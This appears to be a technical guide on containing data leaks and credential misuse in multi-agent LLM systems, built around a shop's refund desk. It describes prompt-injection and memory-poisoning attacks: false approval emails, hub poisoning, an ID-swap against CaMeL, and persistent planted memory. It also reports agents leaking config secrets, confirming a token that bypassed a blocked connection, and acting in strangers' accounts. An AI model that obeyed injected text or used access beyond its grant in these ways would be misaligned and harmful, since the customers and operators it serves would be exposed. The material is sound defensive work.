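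In one set of experiments, the average leakage estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Training the agents to reveal less cut the five-agent figure to 0.14, while success on harmless questions fell from 87% to 81%. This training requires access to the model's weights, so companies that rent their models from a provider can't use it.

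Ogundoyin and Ikram checked their own runs for this kind of inference and confirmed none in 179,098 cases where someone might work out a value from hints in one channel, two channels or two agents' combined views. Other data or a cleverer observer might give a different result, but a team with limited time should first stop agents from passing values on directly.

### Which details spread most

Card numbers and national identity numbers spread less than one might expect. In Liu and colleagues' tests with Llama, times and places leaked most, names leaked little, and regulated identifiers hardly leaked at all. The pattern was similar for Gemini-3.7-Flash in Ogundoyin and Ikram's hierarchy, where it never passed phone numbers, email addresses or social security numbers to added agents, but passed internal notes in 36.4% of cases and a criminal history in 63.6%.

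A likely reason is that models have learned to treat identifiers as sensitive but facts about a person's life as useful background. A model summarising the customer's case has a reason to include her hospital stay, because it explains why she wrote late, but no such reason to include her card number. A review that searches only for identifiers could therefore find nothing while agents pass on the detail she would most want kept private.

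### Filters and redaction

The most common defences work on the final output, so they do nothing about messages between agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested defences on a selected set of attack-free scenarios. A filter on the final output cut leaks there from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. An instruction to protect privacy cut output leaks to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%. Such instructions seem to change what models write for the user but have little effect on what they write to each other.

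A history filter acts at the right place, between one agent and the next, but none of these studies tested the filters that agent frameworks supply. A filter that removes tool calls still leaves private details in ordinary messages, and one that searches for phone number and postcode patterns would miss many paraphrases. Of the 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as a sentence about diabetes treatment in place of a diagnosis code.

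Redaction replaces or removes sensitive values but keeps the rest of a message. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested a prototype that redacted messages and memory in 120 scenarios. Internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents lost data they needed. The prototype masked fields that were in the scenario's private record but not on the allowed list. A real support desk has no complete list of the private information a customer might put in an email, so it should expect weaker results.

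Ogundoyin and Ikram cite the same benchmark for two different drops in task success from redaction, 30 to 65 points in one place and 4.7 points in another. The prototype lowered task success by 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 8.2. The larger figure appears to come from a separate test of 50 scenarios in which agents could share no sensitive data at all, where the success rate that remained, not the drop, was between 35% and 65%.

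Blanket redaction also removes values that the recipient is allowed to have. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a tool called RECONS that detects possible private values in a message, checks whether the recipient may see each one, and changes only those the recipient may not see. It replaces identifiers with encrypted values in the same format, replaces names with pseudonyms, and rewords or removes sensitive passages.

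RECONS was tested on 405 scenarios that had not been used to develop it. Without redaction, 96.7% of forbidden values remained readable to someone unauthorised. The table compares RECONS with two simpler policies and with Presidio, an open-source redaction tool.

| Method | Forbidden values still readable | Permitted values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
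| Allow-list by field, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS kept far more permitted values than blanket redaction and stopped almost as many forbidden ones. But the allow-list stopped nearly as many forbidden values as RECONS and kept every permitted one. Most of RECONS's advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having a policy about which fields agents may share, and checking the recipient added only about half a point of protection. The test had little room to show a larger benefit because only 10 scenarios contained permitted values, 303 instances in all. The recipient check would matter more at a support desk where the records agent may see an address but the payments agent may not.

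The column of permitted values also needs caution, because the paper reports that 0% of them survived with no redaction, although by its own definition all of them should have. The researchers also didn't measure whether agents still completed their tasks. A model scored how well the text kept its meaning, giving blanket redaction 99.3% and RECONS 83.5%, but the researchers don't treat this score as a measure of practical usefulness.

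Every method let through more than a quarter of forbidden values, mostly because the software failed to detect them. Missed detections accounted for 95.5% of RECONS's failures. It left readable 17.6% of names and similar values, 23.3% of identifiers, and 55.7% of details that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as a diagnosis or an internal note. Models also pass on this last group most readily. In early tests, the detector found 85% of identifiers in messages between agents but only 39% in tool inputs, where a value may appear without the surrounding words that would identify it.

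For the kettle refund, the shop can avoid much of this detection problem by having the coordinator fill in an order number and an amount instead of writing a free-text brief. Ordinary code could check that the order number matches an existing order, that the amount is a number, and that nothing else is present, so there would be no field for the hospital stay. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this permission-based approach. If the shop forgets a field the payments agent needs, the refund fails visibly.

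Replacing a forbidden value with a realistic substitute can cause errors that are harder to notice than those caused by a plain marker such as "[removed]". If the policy wrongly bars the payments agent from seeing order numbers, format-preserving encryption could give the agent another customer's order number. The marker is safer for any value that an agent might act on.

A fixed form is less suitable for the long dispute, where the next agent needs to know what the shop promised and why. The coordinator has to explain that in prose, and a field called "reason" can include private details such as a customer's hospital stay. The shop could limit redaction to that field, so that a missed detail exposes a sentence or two instead of the whole history. It could also have a person read the text before it goes to an agent outside the company.

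## Which agent holds which credentials

An agent's credentials determine what it can do, even when briefs and filters limit what it knows. Credentials create two dangers. An agent may read a key and disclose it, for example by copying it into a reply or a log. An agent that can use a key without reading it may also be persuaded to misuse it, as when the payments agent pays out 200 dollars because an email claims a manager approved it.

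Isolating contexts works well against disclosure, because an agent that never receives the key as text can't repeat it. It works less well against misuse, because the payments agent has to act on requests, and the brief it receives may contain a false one. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested IsolateGPT, a research system in which a central model, the hub, plans the work and each tool sits behind its own isolated model. They planted hostile instructions in a database that the system searched for background. Depending on the type of harm, 3% to 6% of attacks succeeded when the instructions reached only the isolated models, compared with 43% to 55% when they reached the hub. For attacks aimed at financial harm, poisoning the hub worked about as often (51%) as attacking an agent with no defences (50%). The support desk's coordinator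 has the same role as the hub, so isolating the specialists gives little protection once the coordinator accepts a false claim.

### Four places to keep a key

A designer can put a credential in text that the model reads, in an environment or state object that all the agents share, in a separate store for each agent, or with a broker. A broker is an ordinary program outside the models that holds the credential and attaches it to requests it approves.

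| Where the key is | Who can read it | Who can use it | What the logs show | How to revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Every agent with the text in its context, and anyone who can open a saved copy | Anyone who can read it | The key itself | Replace it at the service that accepts it; deleting one copy leaves the others |
| Common environment or state object | Every agent's tool code, and any model whose tools print it | Every agent | One identity for all agents, and the key if a tool prints it | Replace it, which interrupts every agent |
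| Assigned to each agent | That agent's tool code | That agent | Which agent acted | Cancel that agent's key; the others keep working |
| Broker | The broker | Agents whose requests the broker approves | Each request and decision, without the key | Tell the broker to refuse, then replace the key in one place |

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case involving the first two placements. A project's instructions directed a coding assistant to an access token in a configuration file, which also contained production passwords and a login token for a human resources system. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to the outside company that ran its model. In a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. The account comes from NordLayer,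 a security company whose monitoring product found the incident, and TechRadar cites no independent confirmation.

Sharing one key among all agents also makes misuse hard to trace. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that a fixed API key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives broad access to a service. If the intake and payments agents use the same payment key, the refund service's records can't show which of them issued a refund. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it.

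At the support desk, the intake agent would get a mailbox login, the records agent a read-only database login, and the payments agent a refund key. A hostile email would then first reach an agent that can't issue refunds. But the credentials are separate only if each agent's tools run under a different operating system account or in a different container, so that no agent can read another's credentials. Some credentials are also avoidable. Microsoft's specialists, for example, worked without a login to the conversation store.

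With a broker, the payments agent's model produces a tool call containing an order number and an amount. The harness forwards the call to the broker, which runs under its own account. The broker checks the request, adds the key, calls the refund service and returns only a confirmation number. It also has to remove the key from error messages, because some services repeat parts of a failed request in their reply.

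A broker prevents disclosure of credentials, but it can still be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. If it checks only that the request came from the payments agent, it will approve a 200-dollar refund that someone made up in an email. It has to compare the request with facts that the email's sender can't change, such as the price in the order's row and whether the shop has already refunded the order. Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's call for comments, proposes a three-part design for programming agents, with an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program that carries out approved actions. Large-scale tests of brokers with teams of agents are hard to find.

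The broker also has to be the only route to the service. In NordLayer's second incident, the approved connection blocked an assistant from accessing a company's internal documentation. An employee asked whether a newly created API token would work instead, and the assistant confirmed that it did.

A broker can ask a person to approve a request, but NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The shop could have the broker approve ordinary refunds by rule and send a person only the exceptions, such as a refund above the order's price.

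### How saved state exposed secrets in LangChain

A flaw in langchain-core, LangChain's central library, could leak a key without any agent reading the environment. The flaw was in serialization, which turns a program's objects into text for storage and later rebuilds them. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in an open database of software flaws, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10.

LangChain marked its own saved objects with a reserved label. One kind of object stood for a secret, and its saved form contained only the name of an environment variable. When LangChain loaded the object, it filled in the variable's value. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), the saving code didn't check whether ordinary data contained the same label. An attacker could therefore make data look like a saved secret, and the loading code would replace it with the real secret.

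The data could come from a model, because a prompt injection could influence the metadata fields in its response. LangChain saved and reloaded those fields during normal work, such as streaming events or keeping a message history. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, counted 12 affected uses. It also found an object that sent a web request as soon as LangChain created it, so an attacker could receive a secret without seeing the agent's replies.

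At a support desk built on an affected version, a hostile email could have led the intake agent to produce such metadata. If the harness then saved and reloaded the message history, the payment key could have entered the history as text, and later agents in a handoff chain would have read it. Separate contexts wouldn't have stopped the lookup, because the framework's own code fetched the key. Keeping the payment key in a broker would have stopped the framework from fetching it, though a key for the model provider might still have been in the environment.

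Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain fixed it within three weeks in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. The new versions escape the reserved label and no longer load secrets from the environment by default. Cyata sells software for overseeing agents, so it benefits if the flaw appears serious, but LangChain's advisory confirms the mechanism. Neither account reports an actual theft.

The fix was incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026) describes a related flaw, with a severity of 8.2, in both fixed versions. Older parts of LangChain still rebuilt more kinds of objects than they needed to, and some of those objects might read credentials or contact outside servers when created. The attack works only if an application accepts structured data from outsiders and keeps that structure in its run records. An application that converts incoming messages to plain text first is unlikely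 to be exposed. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 contain the second fix, so a team that last upgraded in December 2025 should upgrade again.

### Delegating one refund

One way to limit refunds is to have a broker hold a powerful key. The other is to give the payments agent a weaker credential, so that someone who steals it or deceives the agent can do little damage.

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one system limited access to another through tokens instead of passwords. An authorization server issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits a particular task. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published the specification in 2020 as RFC 8693.

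The new token can identify only the user, which is called impersonation, or both the user and the agent acting for them, which is called delegation. Under impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. Delegation suits the support desk better because the refund service can then record who gave the authority and which agent used it.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for a 40-dollar toaster in order 9031. She can ask for the money but has no authority to pay it out, so the user in this exchange is the support manager, whose own token allows refunds of up to 200 dollars. The exchange works as follows:

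1. After the records agent has found the order, the harness contacts the authorization server and proves its own identity. Without this check, anyone who stole a token could trade it for others.
2. The harness sends two tokens. The subject token identifies the manager, and the actor token identifies the payments agent.
3. It names the refund service as the place where it will use the new token, and requests permission for one refund of up to 40 dollars on order 9031.
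4. The server checks both tokens and applies the shop's policy. It can refuse, or grant less than the harness asked for, in which case it has to state what it granted.
5. The server returns a token that expires after 300 seconds.
6. The payments agent's tool code, not its model, presents the token to the refund service. The service checks the order, the amount and the time, pays the refund and marks the token as used.

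The new token contains this information:

```
on behalf of:  support manager
acting:        payments agent
valid at:      refund service
allows:        one refund, order 9031, at most 40 dollars
expires:       5 minutes after issue
```

RFC 8693 standardises the exchange but not these limits. It represents permissions as a list of short strings whose meaning each service defines, so the shop would have to program the refund service to enforce the order number and the amount. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, standardises how to write such detailed permissions. If the refund service belongs to a payment company that accepts only a fixed API key, the shop needs a broker to enforce the limits.

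If the customer's email falsely states that a manager has approved 200 dollars, the payments agent may believe it, but the refund service will still refuse any amount over 40 dollars and any order except 9031. If the customer lies about the toaster being broken, however, the token still allows a refund of up to 40 dollars. The refund service should also send the money only to the original card, because otherwise an attacker could redirect a permitted refund to a different account.

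Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind on CaMeL, a research defence in which one model fixes the sequence of tool calls before the system reads any untrusted text. A homeowner asked the agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker's text in that message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. The agent made exactly the calls it had planned, but gave access to the attacker instead of the daughter.

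The limits are therefore only as reliable as the program that sets them. If the coordinator's model chooses the amount for step 3, the false 200 dollars could end up in the token. Ordinary code should read the price from the order's row instead. The server also needs a limit across cases, because an attacker who sends messages about fifty real orders could otherwise obtain fifty valid tokens.

A single token can also grant more access than it appears to. If a program asks for permission to "read" and "refund" at both the customer database and the refund service, Jones and colleagues treat this as a request for both permissions at both services. Giving the records and payments agents separate tokens avoids this.

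The short lifetime matters because RFC 8693 does not firmly link the old and new tokens. If the shop cancels the manager's token, the refund token may remain valid until it expires, unless the shop has built a way to cancel both. Five minutes is enough for a refund that takes the agents about 30 seconds. If a person must approve the refund first, the harness should request the token after the approval.

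A stolen token could still work for those five minutes. Another OAuth extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key, so a token copied from a log is useless without that key. The most valuable secret is then the key the authorization server uses to sign tokens. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes an attack in which foreign actors stole a signing key, used it to forge tokens, and took more than 60,000 emails from one government agency.

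### Tokens that a holder can narrow but not widen

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server each time an agent needs a narrower token. With macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, the holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone. Macaroons rely on a function called HMAC, which combines a key with some text to produce a code. Anyone with the key can recompute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The refund service starts with a secret root key, and each new restriction uses the previous code as its key:

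```
s0 = HMAC(root key, token identifier)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "order 9031 only")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most 40 dollars")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "expires at 10:05")
```

The payments agent's tool code receives the identifier, the three restrictions and s3. It can add a fourth restriction by computing HMAC(s3, new restriction). It would need s2 to remove the expiry time, and it can't recover s2 from s3. Adding "at most 100 dollars" wouldn't help an attacker, because the refund service requires the request to meet every restriction, including the 40-dollar one. The service checks the token by recomputing the whole chain from the root key.

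Every service that checks a macaroon holds a secret it could also use to create one. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures instead, so a service can check a token with the issuer's public key but can't issue one.

| | Token exchange | Macaroon | Biscuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the token | Authorization server | Any holder | Any holder |
| Contact with a server | For every new token | None for narrowing | None for narrowing |
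| What a checking service needs | Varies, often the server's public key | The secret root key | The issuer's public key |
| Names the acting agent | Yes, under delegation | Only if the shop adds it | Only if the shop adds it |
| Effect of cancelling the original | Narrower tokens may stay valid | Cancels narrower copies too, if services check a cancellation list | The same as for a macaroon |

Narrowable tokens suit a coordinator that starts many short jobs, since its harness can make a narrower token for each job locally. Token exchange gives the shop a central place to record requests and refuse them. In either design, the broad token has to stay in ordinary code. If the coordinator's model can read it, an attacker can instruct the model to reveal it, and narrower tokens don't protect against that.

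### Rules that follow a request from agent to agent

A token limits what one agent can do at one service, but it doesn't record how a request reached that agent. SEAgent, a framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, does record this. It uses mandatory access control, in which the operating environment enforces central rules that individual programs can't override. The researchers define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires. Because no program can determine that minimum in advance, SEAgent looks for risky paths instead.

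SEAgent keeps a graph of each run, whose nodes are the user, agents, tools and searchable databases, and whose arrows show the information passed between them. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is personal. Agents and databases have similar labels. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its rules, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, even if the path passes through trusted agents. Another blocks sensitive personal data from reaching an email tool.

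The researchers tested the rule about untrusted agents in a home with a web search agent from an outside supplier and a trusted agent that controlled the locks. The search agent's hidden instructions made it ask the lock agent to open the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent complied. SEAgent traced the request back to the untrusted agent and blocked it.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, prompt injections succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an undefended agent, 0.8% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark, where up to 80% of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent.

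These zeros depend on correct labels, which the researchers produced with a language model and then checked by hand. If the labels are correct, a rule that blocks every path from untrusted data to a sensitive tool will stop attacks that take that path, so it is more informative to measure how much legitimate work the rule also blocks. In a single-agent test, SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks, both of which used Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would reopen the path that the rule had blocked.

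SEAgent clears every agent's context after each user request and uses a model to select which earlier entries to bring back. With this memory switched on, SEAgent got 50% of two-tool tasks right, compared with 74% for an undefended agent, but it did better on one-tool tasks (78% against 76%) and on tasks with three or more tools (78% against 67%). In two multi-agent scenarios, it used 32% and 39% fewer tokens than a system that kept everything, and overall success rose by 2 and 11 percentage points. The researchers didn't enforce the security rules in those scenarios, so the results don't show how often the rules would interrupt a team of agents at work. The evidence on confused deputies comes from worked cases because no large benchmark existed.

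SEAgent's standard rule against prompt injection would block every refund at the support desk, because every refund starts with an email from a stranger and ends with a sensitive action. The shop could set SEAgent to require a person's approval each time, but this would soon lead to the careless approvals that NIST describes. SEAgent also allows permanent exceptions for a path, but an exception for refunds would remove protection from the path that most needs it. Its rules can check a tool's inputs against a text pattern, but matching a pattern can't verify that 40 dollars is the right price for order 9031. The shop would still need a broker or a narrow token to enforce that. SEAgent would be more useful for blocking paths that should never occur, such as one from the email reader to a tool that changes customer records.

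SEAgent also allows any action that matches no rule, the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. If someone adds a refund tool and mislabels it as low-sensitivity, nothing fails and nobody gets a warning. A shop with a handful of tools could instead block everything by default and list the few permitted paths.

### Where the standards stand

Developers can already use finished standards to issue short-lived, narrow tokens, but they lack an agreed way to describe a chain of agents across different companies' systems. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that the existing specifications supply the parts but no consistent format for recording who acted for whom. McGuinness submitted the proposal to the IETF as an individual, and the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

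NIST is working on guidance through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). A draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. It asked, too, whether a user authorized to see several pieces of data is also authorized to see what an agent infers by combining them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that the paper drew about 650 responses and that respondents disagreed over whether to adapt existing standards or create new ones, with more support for adapting them.

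*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out NIST's ten principles on 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets call for agents to have their own identities, for access to be minimal, temporary and revocable, and for records that agents can't alter. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as a broker or a scoped token does. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

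| Document | Subject | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Token exchange and delegation | IETF Proposed Standard since 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests; Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Detailed permissions; protection for stolen tokens | IETF Proposed Standards since 2023 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying permissions through a chain of services | Still in development when NIST described it in August |
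| OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation | A common format for chains of actors | Individual draft from April, with an expiry date of 1 November |
| NIST IR 8587 | Protecting tokens from theft and forgery | Final guidelines, September 2026 |
| NIST concept paper | Scope of a project on agent identity | Draft, February 2026 |
| NIST design tenets | Principles for agent identity systems | Blog post, October 2026 |
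| NIST practice guide | Worked examples with commercial products | Planned |

NIST (2026) announced the final token guidelines on 15 September. They cover lifetimes, revocation and logging for signed tokens in general, so the shop can apply them to the refund token now. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still open for comment in mid-November, according to its page. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI. A team that adopts one of the draft formats should keep it in a single component, such as the broker, so that it won't have to change every agent if the draft changes.

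## Memory that lasts beyond one task

The refund token expires after five minutes, but an agent's saved note about the same refund can last for years. Agents save notes because a model otherwise retains nothing from one job to the next. The notes also connect agents that a designer has kept apart, since one agent can later read what another wrote.

### How agents write and read memory

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of lasting memory: facts, records of past tasks and their outcomes, and procedures for similar jobs. It also describes four ways to add an entry. A user, or a document the agent reads, can tell the agent to remember something. The agent's standing instructions can tell it to save whatever seems relevant. The harness can have a model summarise a conversation that has grown too long or ended, and then store the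 summary. Some agents also write up a finished job as a procedure. In all but the first case, a model decides what to keep, and it may save details such as the customer's hospital stay.

Agents read memory back in two ways. *SMSR* (2026) describes similarity search, in which software converts the current request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored entries with the closest numbers, and adds them to the context. The other way is to load memory automatically when a session starts. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, does this by copying its memory into the system prompt, while OpenClaw's agent sees stored entries only if it calls a search tool.

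An agent that loads shared memory when it starts does not have a fresh context. The payments agent may receive a one-sentence brief, but its first request to the model also contains whatever earlier agents saved, perhaps about other customers. A reviewer who logs that request on a newly installed test system will miss this because the memory is still empty. To catch it, the reviewer has to fill the memory with entries from several invented customers before running the test.

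Checkpoints and resumed sessions also bring back old text, although a team may not think of them as memory. Suppose a manager refuses a refund that has been waiting overnight. If the harness then restores the payments agent from the evening's checkpoint, the agent's context still contains the email claiming that a manager has approved 200 dollars, but not the refusal. The harness should check who is asking before it resumes a session, and the agent's tools should look up the price and the refund's status again before paying.

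*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) studies attacks in which hostile text enters saved state during one interaction and takes effect during a later, unrelated request. A test that ends with the session can't detect these attacks. Leading agents remained vulnerable to them even when they resisted most attacks within a single interaction.

### When someone reads another person's entry

In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), Manish Bhattarai and Minh Vu of Los Alamos National Laboratory give a hypothetical example of an agent that serves a whole research group. As one scientist runs crystallography experiments, the agent learns which methods and parameters the scientist prefers and saves them in a shared "playbook". When a colleague later asks what the group has been working on, the agent summarises the playbook and reveals the first scientist's unpublished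 research direction. The leak requires no attacker, because the agent saves whatever helps with the next task and cannot tell which parts are private.

The support desk could do the same by saving a precedent such as "waived the 30-day limit on order 8812, customer was in hospital". Later agents can use the precedent, but they have no use for the order number or the hospital stay. Such entries are probably common, since El Yagoubi and colleagues found forbidden fields in shared memory in 46.7% of their two-agent runs.

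*Whose Credential Is It?* (So, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reading someone else's entry leads to harm. The researchers filled a common store with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users of shopping, email and payment apps. In their main setup, search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required. The rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 setups, and only dividing the store by user reduced it to zero. However, agents rarely used these logins. With ordinary search results, one model acted in another person's account in 0 to 3 of 60 tasks, depending on the wording of the notes.

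The researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with a stranger's and presented it, without a name, as one of the user's records. Each of the seven models tested used the stranger's account in 28 to 33 of 35 tasks and changed something in it in 4 to 15. In one run, an agent bought earbuds with the stranger's saved card and passed every check in the benchmark, which covered only whether the task was complete. The setup was deliberately risky, so the rates don't estimate how often such mistakes happen in practice. But similar conditions could arise at a real shop when a new customer has no saved entries.

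In Help Net Security's *If you do one security check this quarter, make it agent memory*, Chris Latimer, whose company Vectorize sells memory software, reports finding keys and credentials in plain text in the memory of coding agents. He says most products keep individual users' memories separate, but few offer finer controls for memory shared by a team.

### A memory service that ignored who was asking

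Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested those finer controls on MemClaw, a commercial service their own team built. MemClaw divides each client's agents into groups, and an entry can be visible to one agent, one group or the whole client. They identified four ways shared memory fails and tested each on the live service.

| Failure | At the support desk | Test | Result |
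|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized leakage | The intake agent reads a note meant for the payments agent | 164 searches for entries that the agent shouldn't see | 72 returned the entry |
| Stale propagation | An agent uses an address that another has already corrected | 120 reads of new entries by agents in the writer's group | 117 found the entry |
| Contradiction persistence | "Refund approved" and "refund refused" both remain active | 200 pairs of conflicting entries | The service accepted both entries in 90 pairs and marked the older one outdated in all 90 |
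| Provenance collapse | Nobody can tell where "refund approved" came from | 50 chains of four linked entries | All 50 led back to their origin, with the right writers |

The most serious fault was in the code that fetched an entry by its identifier. MemClaw's gateway correctly identified the calling agent and passed that identity to the read handler, but the handler ignored it and checked only that the entry belonged to the same client. The handler was therefore another confused deputy, allowing an agent at trust level 1 to read another group's entry although the rules required level 2.

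The operator fixed the handler on 31 May 2026, a day after the tests. In a retest, it refused all 36 forbidden reads and allowed all 36 reads by agents at level 2. It now answers a forbidden request as though the entry doesn't exist, so an agent can't tell from a refusal whether the entry exists.

The retest didn't cover search, which had returned the forbidden entry in 72 of 164 attempts (44%). By design, only 20 of those attempts came from agents in the owner's group, so at least 52 of the leaks crossed between groups. A separate test found no leaks between groups in 80 searches, and Margalit and colleagues don't reconcile the two results. A team considering a memory service should test search and direct fetching separately, using each agent's own key.

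The contradiction test exposed a second fault. MemClaw rejected 206 of the 400 entries, mostly because a filter for near-duplicates ran before the check for contradictions. "Refund approved on order 9031" and "refund refused on order 9031" are nearly identical as text, so the filter could discard the correction and leave the approval active. Repetitive wording in the test itself caused some of the rejections. Margalit and colleagues propose checking for contradictions first.

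The perfect result for origins shows only that the service preserves links it is given, because the test program supplied every link. Agents in ordinary use might not record them. The study also doesn't compare the service with others, and its strongest evidence is in the results that are unfavorable to its authors' own product.

### When a false entry shapes later work

A hostile entry in an agent's memory can do harm long after the agent has finished with the material it came from. Cisco demonstrated this with Claude Code in an attack it calls MemoryTrap. After a user let the agent set up an untrusted software project, the attack altered the agent's memory for every project on the computer, and the effects survived new sessions and restarts. When the researchers asked the altered agent where to store an API key, it recommended a source file that the whole team would share, advised against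 the safer options and gave no warning.

The memory was this influential because the version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated them as the user's own rules. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and any program running under that user's account, and that users are responsible for vetting the software they install. Such a program can therefore still change the memory files, although they now carry less authority. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers calls the removal the right fix for the path they found, but asks how many other tools still trust whatever they have stored. Cisco demonstrated the attack, and its account describes no actual victims.

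Dash and colleagues compared how well planted memory entries survive in two products, OpenClaw and Hermes. They ran 3,240 test cases using the same model in both, and counted separately how often hostile text entered memory and how often a stored entry affected a later session.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text entered memory | 34% | 67% |
| A stored entry affected a later session | 17% | 65% |

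Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The researchers attribute the difference in the second row to automatic loading, since Hermes loads a hostile entry into the context of every later session. That is plausible, but the two products differ in other ways and the study used only one model. Changing only the loading method within one product would isolate its effect.

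False entries also arise without an attacker. An agent may record a customer's claim as a fact, or save a permission but not its withdrawal. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) names the problem of memory containing authority that nobody granted, and traces it to two errors: treating a restatement as a change of permission, and failing to store a real change.

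### Controls on what memory holds

The first control is a separate memory store for each user and, where agents have different duties, for each agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic users in which dividing the store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the results could each stop leaks between users. Separate stores are the safest default, because a query without the owner filter exposes everyone's entries in a shared store, while a query to the wrong agent's store for the same customer exposes only that customer's entries.

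Keeping memories separate prevents agents from sharing what they learn. If the records agent discovers that order numbers from the shop's old system need a leading zero, an agent serving the next customer has to discover it again. In a study by So and colleagues, keeping only the current user's notes left memory empty in 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. That figure overstates the loss, since the discarded notes were other people's logins, but it does point to a practical problem. A filter that runs after the search can discard every result even when the user has relevant entries further down the ranking. Searching only within the user's own store avoids this. The lesson about leading zeros belongs in a common store, which needs the remaining controls.

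The intake agent reads email from strangers, so it shouldn't be able to write to the common store. Bhattarai and Vu would enforce such limits in ordinary code outside the model. Each piece of information and each store gets a sensitivity label, and the code allows a write only if the destination is at least as restricted as the source. By default, it blocks writes that reach other users, and anyone releasing information must use a logged step. Bhattarai and Vu propose targets, including no leaks and fewer than 5% of actions wrongly blocked, but report no test results.

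Every entry also needs a record of which user, agent and message it came from, and when, and that record has to survive rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads an untrusted web page and summarises it in its own words. The note then looks like the agent's own harmless memory. A summary should therefore carry the label of the least trusted material that went into it.

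How the source is shown to the model also matters. When So and colleagues named the owner inside the sentence containing each login, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A tag at the end of the line was much less effective, and Claude Sonnet 5 still misused the login in 28 of 35 tasks. When the entries wrongly named the current user as owner, two models used the stranger's login in 13 and 19 of 35 tasks, and in 32 and 30 with another format. The harness should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session, never from the text of a message. Even a correct name only influences the model, so it can't replace a separate store.

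A person or program should review each entry before it is shared. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes keeping entries from untrusted sources in a separate area until the software running the agents promotes them. Promoted entries that load automatically have a fixed structure and little authority, which makes free-form notes harder to keep. At the support desk, a manager could shorten the precedent about order 8812 to "waive the 30-day limit if illness delayed the customer", which preserves the lesson without mentioning the patient.

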